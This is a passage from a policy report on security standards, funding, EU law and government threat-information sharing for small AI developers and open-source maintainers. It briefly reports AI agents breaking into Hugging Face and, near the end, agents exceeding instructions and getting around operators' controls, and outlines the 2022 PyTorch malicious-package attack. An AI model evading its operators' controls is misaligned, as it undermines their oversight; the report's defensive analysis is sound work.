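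The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* gives a less favorable figure of just over 31,000 organizations holding a certificate in early 2024, fewer than 1% of the more than 5 million eligible. Most of those 5 million are self-employed people. CyberSmart's comparison is more relevant to a startup with staff, although the larger group includes self-employed maintainers.

CyberSmart estimates that firms renew 85% to 90% of the scheme's certificates. But very few micro firms have one. If the share that do keeps rising by 23% a year, as it did in the latest year, it will take about nine years to reach 10%.

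### Why firms join, and why most don't

In the year to June 2026, the most common reason firms gave for seeking a certificate was to give their customers confidence (40%). Another 30% wanted to improve their security in general. About 29% needed a certificate because of a contract, regulator, insurer or grant, and commercial contracts accounted for slightly more of these certificates than government contracts did. CyberSmart points out that some of the firms seeking to give customers confidence may have felt the same pressure from them, even without a contract requiring a certificate.

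Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), commissioned by DSIT, suggests that government contracts are an important reason for adopting a voluntary standard. It surveyed 606 organizations that held a certificate or had let one lapse. The most common main reason for first getting certified, given by 35%, was that a government contract required it. Firms that join because of a contract may give a different reason when they renew.

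Most small firms have no such customer, and their own losses from breaches give them little reason to join. In the government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, the middle half of businesses put the cost of their most disruptive breach at between £0 and £200, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. A small firm with a 50% chance of a £200 breach each year would have an expected loss of £100, so it would lose money by paying £320 for a certificate even if the certificate prevented every breach.

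This calculation leaves out rare disasters. Computer Weekly cites other government research that puts the average cost at £195,000 per incident, though the government describes this as the average for a significant incident. The calculation also leaves out harm to other people. If someone stole the insurance startup's files, the theft would mostly harm the people whose claims letters were in them. A firm that considers only its own typical losses will therefore spend too little on security, even if it fully understands the risk.

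### Separating the controls from the firms that choose them

Ministers usually defend Cyber Essentials with insurance data. According to The Record, cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark said in 2024 that certified organizations were 92% less likely to make a claim. Pye Tait Consulting cites an earlier figure of 80% fewer claims, from 2022 data comparing organizations with and without certificates under the same insurance policy.

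Neither figure shows how many claims the controls prevented. Suppose careful firms make 2 claims per 1,000 firms each year and careless firms make 12. Suppose also that every certified firm is careful, but only a fifth of uncertified firms are. Uncertified firms will then average 10 claims per 1,000, so certified firms will make 80% fewer claims even if the certificate has no effect.

The scheme probably attracts some organizations that were already inclined toward good security. Pye Tait Consulting raises this possibility, and most participants thought they would have adopted the controls anyway. Participants also rated their concern about attacks at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for organizations that had never been certified, although certification may itself have made them more aware of the danger.

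There are still good reasons to think the controls work. Pye Tait Consulting cite a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, which found that the controls mitigated 99% of the internet-reachable vulnerabilities it examined, and that none were mitigated without them. This evidence doesn't depend on which firms choose to join, but it concerns vulnerabilities rather than actual break-ins, and a firm gets the full benefit only if it applies every control properly. Three quarters of certified organizations also said they had taken further steps, such as penetration tests or staff training.

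There is little direct evidence that the scheme reduces incidents. Only 8% of its users had noticed fewer incidents since they started using it to manage supplier risks, and 57% found this too difficult to judge. A better test would follow firms that got certified only because a customer suddenly demanded it, since they would be less likely to have differed from other firms beforehand. For now, it seems that the five controls prevent some common attacks, and that the true effect is smaller than 80% or 92%.

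### Requirements from customers and governments

Purchasing rules give firms a motive to adopt a standard that their own losses do not provide. Since 2014, British central government has required Cyber Essentials for contracts that involve personal information or certain computer services. Private buyers have been slower to insist on it. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 61% of users said they were more likely to choose a certified supplier, but only 15% required their suppliers to be certified.

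Large customers are now putting more pressure on businesses to adopt Cyber Essentials. Security on Screen's *NCSC Cyber Essentials scheme marks a decade of boosting businesses’ cyber defences* names six banks that publicly urged businesses to adopt the scheme: Barclays, Lloyds, Nationwide, NatWest, Santander UK and TSB. According to CyberSmart's *NCRCG 2026 Q2 Report* (2026), the banks also committed to giving the scheme a larger role in their supplier checks, and the NCSC has published a playbook that encourages other organizations to use the scheme as a baseline.

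A common certificate can also save a small supplier work. Without one, the insurance startup might have to answer a different security questionnaire from every insurer. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 76% of users said certification reduced the burden of satisfying customers in this way. A startup with ten customers may find this more convincing than statistics about attacks.

The US Department of Defense has gone much further with its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Since 2017, suppliers that handle certain sensitive information have had to follow 110 security requirements from NIST, but for years the department largely relied on their own assurances that they complied. In 2019, its inspector general found that contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements. The department created CMMC in response, and its rules began to appear in contracts in November 2025,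 with outside assessments due to follow a year later.

The lowest level has 15 basic requirements, and firms assess themselves every year. The next level has the full 110, and most firms at this level need an outside assessment every three years. The department estimated what the checks would cost a small firm:

| CMMC assessment | Approximate cost to a small firm | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
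| Level 1, self-assessment | $6,000 | One year |
| Level 2, self-assessment | $37,000 | Three years |
| Level 2, outside assessment | $105,000 | Three years |

These estimates exclude the cost of the controls themselves, because the department assumed that suppliers had already put them in place. The outside assessment comes to $35,000 a year. If the insurance startup earned a 10% profit on defense work, it would need $350,000 in defense sales a year just to cover the assessment. Many startups would sensibly decide not to bid. The department expected more than 50,000 small firms to need this assessment, so it could lose some suppliers it wanted.

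CMMC is too new to show whether outside assessments reduce break-ins, but the earlier failure shows that a contract clause may not change much if nobody checks compliance. CMMC may soon matter more to AI developers. In December 2025, Congress directed the department to develop a security framework for the AI systems it buys, building on existing frameworks such as CMMC.

Purchasing rules influence only developers that sell something. A company with a defense contract has to secure the open-source libraries in its product, but the maintainers of those libraries have no contract and aren't paid to help the company comply.

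### Grants to open-source projects

Open-source software is worth far more to its users than its developers receive for it. Neaher cites a Harvard Business School estimate that open-source software would cost $4.15 billion to recreate but is worth $8.8 trillion to the firms that use it. Most users pay nothing, and the funding that exists is uneven. Help Net Security's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026) reports that the Linux Foundation brought in about $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation brought in $2.4 million. Apache maintains Log4j, the logging library whose 2021 flaw put an estimated 10% of all digital assets at risk.

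A grant can pay for security work that no single user wants to fund. GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, which Neaher mentions as a small version of what she recommends, is one of the few programs with published results. It gives each project about $10,000, and the maintainers attend a three-week security program. GitHub reported in August 2025 that maintainers of the first 71 projects had fixed more than 1,100 problems that its code scanner had found and had dealt with 176 leaked passwords and keys.

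This comes to roughly $650 per problem fixed, which seems cheap, although some of the problems may have been harmless and GitHub had no comparison group. The projects applied to take part, so their maintainers may have been unusually keen to improve security, just as careful firms may be more likely to join Cyber Essentials. The figures on leaked keys are still encouraging, because three weeks of paid security work might have been enough to get LiteLLM's exposed key revoked.

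Whether funding improves security in the long run is harder to establish. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* suggests using OpenSSF Scorecard to study how funding affects security practices. The think tank tried this in 2024 with popular npm and PyPI packages. Packages with more funders tended to have somewhat better scores, but other comparisons were inconclusive. The positive result is hard to interpret because donors may prefer projects that are already well run.

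Grants fit volunteer projects better than purchasing rules do because they pay for work that the rules only require. Their main weakness is that they end, and a maintainer who accepts $10,000 to set up a more secure release process still has to run it after the money is gone. Funders could reduce this problem by paying smaller amounts over several years, though one large grant attracts more publicity.

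### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act entered into force in December 2024. It requires manufacturers to build security into the software and connected devices they sell in the EU, and to keep fixing vulnerabilities afterwards. Under its original timetable, the duty to report incidents and exploited vulnerabilities starts in September 2026, and most other duties start in December 2027.

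Early drafts of the law alarmed open-source developers. According to Neaher, some feared that different rules in different places would split their international community along national lines. The final law largely leaves volunteers alone. A company that builds a free library into a product it sells is responsible for the product's security and must take reasonable care in choosing its components.

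The law also creates a category called the open-source software steward, an organization, such as a foundation, that provides sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that they are involved in development, report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They don't have to meet the full requirements for manufacturers, and authorities can't fine them. Neaher therefore overstates their role in writing that they will assume responsibility for the security of open-source software.

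The law therefore adds almost no duties for a lone maintainer who charges nothing. It may help them, because companies that must secure their products might rather pay for a library's upkeep than replace it. Those companies might instead send the maintainer more questionnaires. Most of the law probably does not apply to the insurance startup either, since it sells an online service rather than a product that customers install.

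The EU's AI Act also eases its requirements for open-source developers. Anyone who releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source license, with its weights and architecture public, is exempt from much of the technical documentation the law requires. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

This exemption does not apply to models that pose what the law calls systemic risk. The law presumes such risk when a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and the EU can also designate models that took fewer. Developers of these models must evaluate them, test them against attackers, report serious incidents and protect them with adequate cybersecurity. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model, took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, and academic groups are unlikely to reach that threshold.

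A startup that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on the duties of a general-purpose model's developer only if it changes the model substantially. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model, which the insurance startup would never approach. It could still have duties if customers used its system for certain high-risk purposes. These include pricing life or health insurance but not sorting claims.

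Smaller firms also face smaller fines. For many violations, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A startup with a turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of up to €60,000, which is enough for a founder to take seriously but would not necessarily close the firm.

It is too early to measure how either law affects security. Experience with the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, suggests that a practice required by law may not spread beyond the firms the law binds. A 2021 US order required suppliers to provide these lists when selling software to federal agencies. Help Net Security reports that, despite American and European mandates, the vast majority of open-source applications still don't come with one.

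### RAND's four approaches

Mitch and colleagues arrange ways to govern frontier AI security on a scale from compulsory to voluntary. The table gives their ratings, except in the last column, which is an assessment of what each approach would mean for a smaller developer.

| Approach | Security | Likely compliance | Keeps burden on firms low | Effect on a smaller developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
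| Government-enforced standards, with inspections and penalties | High | High | Low | None, unless its model counts as high-risk; then possibly ruinous |
| Authorization to sell AI to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium | A strong motive if it sells to agencies; otherwise none |
| Industry-led certification, with outside audits | Medium-low | Medium-low | High | Useful if customers ask for it and the audit is cheap |
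| Self-regulation, with government help | Low | Low | High | Free advice, but no new reason to follow it |

Government-enforced standards would need an act of Congress and a new institute in the Department of Commerce. Inspectors could visit developers, government specialists could try to break into their systems, and regulators could suspend operations. Authorization for federal use would work more like CMMC, with tiers based on data sensitivity and the consequences of a failure. An industry body would run the certification program and list certified firms in a public register. Joining would be voluntary, but members that broke its rules would lose their certificates.

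These ratings are judgments informed by interviews and seven US compliance regimes in other industries, not measured effects. From those regimes, Mitch and colleagues concluded that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, and ways to check and enforce compliance, and that security suffers when any of these is weak. This seems right, and the Defense Department's years of trusting its suppliers are a good example. But the study doesn't compare the number of break-ins before and after each regime began, so readers can't tell how much more security a "high" rating provides than a "medium" one.

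The comparison with other industries also has limits. A nuclear plant can't quickly move abroad, and inspectors know where it is and who owns it. Anyone can download a copy of an open-source project, which may have contributors in twenty countries and no legal owner.

Cyber Essentials provides a rough check on the ratings. It falls between federal authorization and industry-led certification, because some government contracts and some customers require it. About half of large British firms have adopted it, but hardly any of the smallest have. A single rating for "likely compliance" can't describe both groups, and smaller developers mostly resemble the smallest firms.

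### Should the rules be binding?

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, make the most careful case for relying on private standards. They admit that such standards aren't ideal, but argue that no available alternative is either. Ideal rules would be democratic, expert, precise and quick to change, but these qualities conflict. Democratic accountability takes time, for example, and detailed rules go out of date faster than vague ones. They therefore compare private standards with regulation as it works in practice.

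Mueller and Yoo prefer private standards because the people who write them know the technology, competing standards let developers find out what works, and a standard can spread across borders without a treaty. They accept that standards don't bind anyone and that large companies may shape them to suit themselves, but think better procedures and government support can keep these problems manageable.

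Mueller and Yoo's argument draws on the success of standards for the internet and mobile networks, which is less relevant to security because the incentives to comply differ. A phone manufacturer has an immediate reason to follow the network's standard, since its phones can't make calls otherwise. But a startup's product can work perfectly without meeting a security standard, at least until someone breaks in, and customers usually can't see the difference. Mueller and Yoo also count cybersecurity and encryption among the fields that standards govern, but the British figures show how few small firms may adopt even a cheap security standard when their customers don't ask for it.

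The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants new laws to build on well-established security practices. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, argue that stronger isolation and monitoring of test systems could have prevented or limited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They want any new law to address such demonstrated risks and close gaps in existing law. In November, McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, added that developers did not detect most of the recent incidents until long afterwards.

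Basing rules on familiar practices helps smaller developers because such rules are easier to understand than ones written for speculative dangers, and many free tools already support those practices. But this approach could burden small developers if lawmakers copied a large laboratory's whole security program into law. Established practice also offers little help with newer problems, such as finding behavior that someone has deliberately planted in a model.

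EFF's examples also weaken the case for leaving security to developers' good judgment. The companies that failed to take basic precautions were some of the richest in the industry and had plenty of experts. If they neglected well-known practices under competitive pressure, a startup with six months of cash left may do so too. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber* argues that engineers can innovate within clear limits and often prefer them to endless ambiguity, and that waiting a decade for federal consensus would mainly protect established firms. This is plausible for a simple rule, but a CMMC assessment is also clear, and its $105,000 cost favors established firms.

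The most serious objection to voluntary schemes is that they miss the people who need them most, because those who wrongly believe they are secure will not look for a standard, however short and cheap it is. Pye Tait Consulting also surveyed 516 organizations that had never been certified. Almost three quarters used no other security scheme or standard, yet they were about as confident in their security as certified organizations were.

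Binding rules would reach some of these firms, but lawmakers tend to exempt the smallest ones for good reasons. The Cyber Resilience Act leaves out unpaid maintainers because a fine would be more likely to make them quit than to improve their code. Neaher makes the same point about compulsory standards, since a volunteer barred from one platform can write code somewhere else. The people with the least time for security can therefore fall outside both voluntary schemes and the law.

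For startups, the most promising combination is probably a short standard, a price in the hundreds of dollars, large customers that require it, and occasional outside checks so that firms can't claim to comply without doing the work. The insurance startup would get certified within weeks if its three largest customers required it. A volunteer who maintains a free library has no such customers, so someone else has to pay for the security work, do it, or build it into the platform the project already uses.

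## How government threat information reaches developers

A startup can have every certificate its customers ask for and still not know that similar firms are currently under attack. Government agencies sometimes know, because they investigate break-ins at many organizations and spy on foreign hackers. In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which explains how AI developers and the government can voluntarily exchange such information. CISA wrote it mainly for partners in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a program for working with companies and other governments, but anyone can send a report.

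### A malicious package at Christmas

One case in the playbook is a December 2022 attack on PyTorch users. PyTorch's developers publish a stable version and a "nightly" version with the latest changes. The nightly version needed a package called torchtriton, which the developers distributed from their own index. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. Python's installer, pip, gave PyPI priority, so people who installed the nightly version with pip on Linux between December 25 and 30 received the malicious package.

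PyTorch says the package ran a hidden program when a user's code loaded it. The program collected up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, the keys used to log in to other machines, and system settings, which often include passwords. It sent this data out through encrypted DNS queries, which normally look up internet addresses. The developers learned of the attack at about 4:40 p.m. GMT on Friday, December 30, and published a warning the next day.

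The package's creator later claimed that they meant no harm and had deleted the data, according to Wiz (2022). Victims couldn't check this, so the sensible course was to replace every password and key on an affected machine.

The attack happened two years before the playbook came out, so it helps show what a good report contains but is not evidence that CISA's process works.

### What a three-person project could report

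CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) includes a checklist of nearly 60 items in nine sections. CISA accepts incomplete reports, which helps because a checklist that long would discourage most volunteers. A developer outside the JCDC can submit a report by email or through an encrypted web form.

The table applies the main parts of the checklist to the PyTorch attack. The last column is an assessment of what a three-person team without a security specialist could manage.

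| Part of the report | What PyTorch's developers could supply | Could a three-person project do it? |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A malicious package had replaced their own | Yes |
| Traces of the attack | The program's hash, the domain that received the data, and the dates | The hash and dates, yes; finding the domain takes skill |
| Affected software | Nightly Linux versions installed with pip, but not stable versions | Yes |
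| Affected users | Anyone who installed the package in those six days and loaded it | Only roughly, because projects seldom know who their users are |
| Wider effects | The kinds of files the program could steal | Partly; they couldn't see what attackers did with stolen keys |
| Repairs | Withdrawn versions, a renamed package and a request to PyPI | Yes |
| The attacker | Very little at first | Usually not, and they should leave it blank |

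The project should protect its users before it writes to CISA. PyTorch's developers removed the affected versions, renamed their package and registered a harmless package under the new name on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack. They also asked PyPI to delete the malicious package. A small project could do all of this and publish a warning in an afternoon, then email the same facts to CISA in perhaps another 20 minutes.

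Finding the domain is the hardest part, because someone has to examine the malicious program without infecting their own machine. A volunteer who doesn't know how to do this safely should send the hash and package name and leave the examination to specialists.

CISA's playbook excludes AI safety topics such as risks to human life and health, as well as fairness and ethics. The university group that worried about its chemistry model could use the playbook if someone broke into its server, but it would have to look elsewhere for advice on whether to publish the weights.

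### Deciding who may see the report

The playbook uses the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients how widely they may share something:

- TLP:RED: only the individual recipients.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT: people in the recipient's organization who need to know.
- TLP:AMBER: those people, plus clients who need the information to protect themselves.
- TLP:GREEN: the recipient's wider community, but not the general public.
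- TLP:CLEAR: anyone.

These labels depend on trust and are unrelated to official secrecy, so a person doesn't need a security clearance to receive a report marked RED.

PyTorch's developers could have marked an early, unconfirmed report AMBER to avoid alarming users over a mistake. Once they had published their warning, they had no reason to restrict the details, and marking the report CLEAR would have let CISA share them with everyone. A three-person project will usually publish its warning within hours, so it should choose CLEAR unless the report contains a user's private data or an unfixed flaw.

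Receiving restricted information is harder for a public project than sending it. Suppose CISA sends the maintainers an AMBER warning that attackers are targeting their release system. They are allowed to tell people in their organization, but it may be unclear who belongs to a project with no legal owner and contributors in a dozen countries. They can't discuss the warning in their usual public forum. Even an unexplained change to the release system could reveal the warning, since anyone can read the code. In practice, two or three trusted people would have to do the work privately.

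### What CISA does with the report

CISA checks a report, combines it with what it already knows and removes the sender's identity. It then decides whom to tell, within the limits the sender has set. Recipients may include companies, other federal agencies, state and local governments, and foreign partners. CISA may also contact victims, publish a warning or work with others to disrupt the attacker's servers.

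In a case like PyTorch's, CISA could add most by reaching people who never read the project's website. A company that received the domain used in the attack could search its network records for machines that had contacted it, and block it in case any were still infected. This would have helped even after PyPI deleted the package. Preventing the first infections would have been much harder, because the developers didn't discover the attack until its sixth day, on the last Friday of the year.

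The project itself might get little back from reporting, so its three volunteers would report mainly to help other people. CISA describes further analysis and shared discussion channels for its JCDC partners, but its fact sheet doesn't commit it to replying to people who submit reports or to meeting any deadline. A developer can email CISA to ask to become a partner, but partnership involves regular planning meetings and would probably take three volunteers more time than it saved.

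The 2015 Act, the main US law protecting this kind of sharing, covers AI information only if it describes a cyber threat or a defense against one. Riley notes in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* that the Act expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it.

### Strategic, operational and tactical information

A report like this one mostly provides tactical information, which helps people detect or stop a particular attack now. Mitch and colleagues distinguish this from operational information, which describes an attacker's campaign and methods, and from strategic information, which helps managers decide what to protect over the coming years.

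The hash and domain from the PyTorch attack are tactical threat information. A computer can search for them without anyone understanding the attack, but the attacker can change both within minutes.

An operational report might describe a group that sends fake support emails to maintainers of AI packages, steals their publishing tokens and releases infected versions. Maintainers could respond by switching to security keys and revoking old tokens. The report would stay useful for months, because inventing a new method is harder for an attacker than buying a new domain.

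As an example of strategic information, suppose US intelligence learned that a foreign government had begun stealing unreleased models from small companies as well as large labs. A startup with a capable private model might then hire a security engineer. The insurance startup could ignore the news, since its model is nearly identical to a public one.

One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much tactical data, which companies can often get elsewhere, and too few assessments that could guide executives. This complaint makes sense for a company with a large security team and its own sensors. A volunteer maintainer has neither, but would also get little use from tactical data such as a list of suspicious addresses, because the project has no corporate network to search. PyPI or a cloud provider could use that list on behalf of thousands of developers.

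For most small teams, operational information is probably the most useful of the three, if it is short and includes something to do. CISA's public catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting is a tactical exception. A startup can automatically check its own list of software against the catalog and fix any matches before the hundreds of flaws that nobody is known to be exploiting.

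### Clearances and declassified summaries

Some of what governments know about attackers is classified, often because publishing it would reveal how they found out. An agency can clear selected company employees to read the original intelligence. It can also write a "tearline," a version that leaves out sensitive sources and methods so that people without clearances can read it.

An employee with a security clearance can see more detail and question the analysts. But clearance requires a background investigation, and the employee must read the most sensitive material in a specially secured room. Mitch and colleagues note that Google already handles classified information, while newer laboratories may not have the facilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the government for easier access to classified information.

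The larger problem for a startup is that a founder with a clearance can't share classified information with employees who lack one. If the insurance startup's founder got a clearance and learned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in its database, she couldn't tell the engineer who runs it. She could order him to replace the database without explaining, but in a twelve-person company he would probably ask why.

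Security clearances are poorly suited to open-source projects. The US government generally gives them only to US citizens, so an American maintainer might learn about a threat and be unable to explain it to a German colleague who controls the releases.

A tearline can reach both startups and open-source developers. In an example from Mitch and colleagues, intelligence agencies write a tearline about a phishing campaign against AI laboratories and send it to a single lead agency, which passes it on. Security teams search their own systems for the signs of the campaign it describes and report the results, even if they find nothing. The lead agency removes the teams' names and sends the combined results to the intelligence agencies, which can then give more detail to the laboratories that found something.

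Negative reports help the agencies estimate how far a campaign has spread. They also create work, since a team must search properly before it can say it found nothing.

Tearlines leave out some information that would help readers judge them. A warning that maintainers should "be alert to suspicious emails" may be based on excellent intelligence, but it looks like generic advice. Agencies may also restrict an unclassified summary with a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label that bars a project from posting it publicly. A fully public warning avoids this restriction, but attackers can read it too. The benefit usually outweighs that risk when the warning describes a method that thousands of teams can block.

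| Form of information | Startup | Public project with foreign contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Classified briefing | One or two cleared employees, who can't brief the rest | Almost unusable |
| Restricted summary | Usable by the people who run its systems | Usable by a few trusted maintainers |
| Public warning | Usable by everyone | Usable by everyone |

### The record of earlier programs

American agencies have been sharing threat information with companies for years, with disappointing results. Interviewees told Mitch and colleagues that the information was sometimes irrelevant or gave them nothing to act on, and that they were confused by the number of agencies that wanted to talk to them. The study cites only two sources for these complaints, a March 2025 interview with an industry expert and a 2015 Congressional Research Service report. The complaints are believable, and older research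 describes similar ones, but this evidence can't show how common they are among AI developers.

The 2015 Act requires the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, to run a system for exchanging signs of attacks with companies. CISA runs this system, called Automated Indicator Sharing, which passes the signs directly between computers. In a September 2020 report, the department's inspector general concluded that the department had made only limited progress on improving information sharing in 2017 and 2018. Mitch and colleagues cite this report when they warn that federal sharing programs have often attracted few users or failed to improve the quality of the information.

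The number of participants alone can't show whether such a program works, because a company that connects to the feed and ignores it still counts. A company that submits thousands of harmless addresses makes the feed look busier while making it less useful. A better measure would be how often participants found or stopped an attack because of something they received, but they would have to keep records of this.

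Automation can also do only part of the work for small teams. A program can compare a list of addresses with network records, but a person must decide what to do about a match. If the insurance startup's engineer got 100 alerts a day and spent two minutes on each, the engineer would use up the 20 hours a month set aside for all the startup's security upkeep in six working days.

Surveys suggest that even firms interested in threat information mostly get it from sources other than government programs and information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), membership bodies where firms in one sector exchange such information. In a 2019 Ponemon Institute survey, only 17% of respondents named an ISAC or similar organization as their primary source, and between 15% and 18% named a government program.

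These figures probably understate how many firms use such sources, because respondents named only their main one. But the survey covered people in North America and the United Kingdom whose organizations already used threat information, so it left out startups that used none. The figures are also seven years old, although nothing in the later interviews suggests that government programs have since become the usual source.

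### The AI-ISAC

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for the Department of Homeland Security to set up an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Existing ISACs mostly serve a sector, such as water or finance, so this would be the first for a particular technology. It would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, which includes many organizations that use AI but don't develop it.

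Just over six months later, on February 3, 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said the government was still deciding how to set up the AI information-sharing center. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a draft memo was circulating among agencies and that Andersen gave no timeline. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he told reporters that officials were considering several options and wanted to balance government and industry leadership without duplicating what private groups already did.

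The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened since. In early July, the newest story in CyberScoop's list of articles on the center was still from February 3. On November 12, President Trump's AI task force discussed progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. For now, developers are better off treating the AI-ISAC as a proposal and sending reports through existing channels.

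Other channels have appeared while the AI-ISAC has been under discussion. In July the White House announced a group through which AI developers and providers of essential services share software flaws found by AI. The group includes developers of open-source models, though the national cyber director did not name them, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. Edwards (2026) reports in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* that CISA also created ANCHOR-CI, a set of advisory councils for critical infrastructure that can operate for an initial two years. Hersman (2026) proposes an AI threat fusion center in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, and Muncaster (2026) describes a proposed private exchange, SAFE, in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. A startup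 with no full-time security staff can't follow all of these channels.

The IT-ISAC, which serves the information technology industry, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that a new center is unnecessary. It says AI is one of many tools attackers use, and nobody has created separate ISACs for phishing or malicious software. Existing ISACs already discuss AI threats, know their members' industries, and have trusted ways of exchanging sensitive information with the government. An agency with intelligence about AI threats could share it through them today.

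The IT-ISAC has a stake in this conclusion, because a new center could compete with it for members and attention. Still, its last point is hard to answer. If an agency isn't sharing useful intelligence now, it probably has none, can't declassify it or doesn't know who needs it. A new center might solve only the last of these problems.

The argument is weaker when AI systems are the target. A hospital's ISAC can explain how criminals use AI to write convincing emails, but its members have little reason to study how someone might steal model weights or tamper with training data. Mitch and colleagues suggest that AI developers could form a special interest group inside the IT-ISAC, which already has groups for subjects like data centers. They would support a separate center if developers clearly wanted one. They also raise the possibility of a looser organization for the AI supply chain, including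 hardware vendors and service providers, which might suit smaller companies better.

A special interest group seems the better first step, because it could start quickly and show whether anyone uses it. But neither design would automatically reach volunteers. An ISAC may charge dues and expect members to be companies, and three maintainers can't attend its meetings during their day jobs. A software foundation or a package registry could join for them and pass on the relevant warnings. The maintainers would then need to read perhaps five messages a year from an organization they already know.

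Mitch and colleagues also want one federal agency to be the main contact for AI laboratories. They consider CAISI, CISA and the NSA, which have different strengths. A main contact would help small teams like the university chemistry group, which may not know which agency to call.

### Free testing and who qualifies

Some agencies will also try to break into an organization's systems, with its permission, and explain how they did it. Their red teams can base attacks on classified knowledge of foreign hackers and spend a long time on one target. A CISA team spent nearly 200 days testing one federal agency's defenses, whereas, according to Mitch and colleagues, commercial red teams typically work for two or three months.

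Several of these services are free, but most are for defense contractors or critical infrastructure operators. The right-hand column below gives an assessment of what each offers a smaller developer.

| Service | Main recipients | Prospects for a smaller developer |
|---|---|---|
| NSA's AI security center | Defense contractors | Good after winning defense work; otherwise only its public guides |
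| CISA red teams | Public bodies and critical infrastructure operators | Possible for an important supplier, but there are few testers |
| Defense Department information-sharing program for contractors | Defense contractors | Free investigation of attacks and malware, if the firm qualifies |
| FBI's InfraGard | Critical infrastructure sectors | Threat information, but no testing |

The NSA set up its center, renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center in 2026, to stay ahead of adversaries who attack AI systems. It shares threat information with defense contractors, tests their security and publishes advice. The Defense Department program can also examine malicious software for a contractor, which would be valuable to a ten-person company that has just been hacked.

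The insurance startup doesn't qualify as a defense contractor. Its customers have a better claim to CISA's help because they are insurers, and insurance is part of the financial sector, which is critical infrastructure. An insurer might be able to have the startup's service included in a test of the insurer's own systems. This would require the startup's consent and an agreement about the other insurers' data on the same servers.

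Even an eligible firm may wait a long time. Mitch and colleagues report that government red teams have trouble hiring and keeping staff while the military wants more of their time. CISA lost red team staff in early 2025 during the Trump administration's efficiency reviews. A former tester told The Register that a team of 100 was let go after the government canceled its contract. CISA was trying to replace staff it had lost in February 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but a small AI startup probably won't be a priority.

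Firms may not want the test either. Government testers could see trade secrets and customer data, and a founder may worry that a bad result will draw regulators' attention. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which the testers work openly with the firm's defenders and explain each step. That would suit a small firm. A secret attack tests whether staff notice an intruder, but a firm with no one monitoring its systems at night already knows it could miss one, and would learn more by working with the testers.

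Teams that can't get a security test can learn from the results of other organizations' tests. In October 2023 the NSA and CISA published a guide to the ten most common mistakes their teams had found in large organizations' networks. Similar reports about AI developers, with the names removed, could help thousands of small teams for little more than the cost of the original tests. The reports would help most if they also covered tests of some small developers, because a team of twelve doesn't make the same mistakes as a laboratory with thousands of employees.

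### Reports about AI agents that exceed their instructions

In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for frontier developers that train and evaluate AI agents. The practices cover incidents in which an agent does something nobody instructed it to do and gets around its operator's controls. They include notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov.

Few smaller developers belong to this audience. The insurance startup uses a finished agent to process claims, so the guidance on training and evaluation isn't written for it. A university group that tests a powerful open-weight agent comes closer, since it could have the same kind of incident with far fewer people to notice it. Either can send a report. But because reporting is voluntary, the government will hear most from developers that have good monitoring and are willing to admit mistakes, and it can't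 assume that developers that don't report had no incidents.

NIST also plans a wider group for organizations that deal with AI incidents, including cyberattacks on AI systems and harm from malfunctions or misuse. MeriTalk reports that this Incident Management Community of Interest would share lessons, hold practice exercises and help NIST decide what guidance to write next. The idea came from a workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST is separately setting up a task group for organizations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. Some of the task group's members commented on the October practices. A startup has more to gain from the wider group, where it could learn from other firms that only use agents, but NIST has not set a start date for that group.

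NIST is also considering how organizations should record and share technical evidence from AI systems. Workshop participants wanted investigators to have an agent's instructions, its output and a record of the tools it used. These records can contain sensitive information. If the insurance startup's agent opened the wrong insurer's files, for example, a complete log might include the claims letters it read. The startup would have to remove the medical details before sharing the log but keep enough to show which files the agent opened and how it got access to them.

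## Vulnerability reports and the capacity of open-source maintainers to fix them

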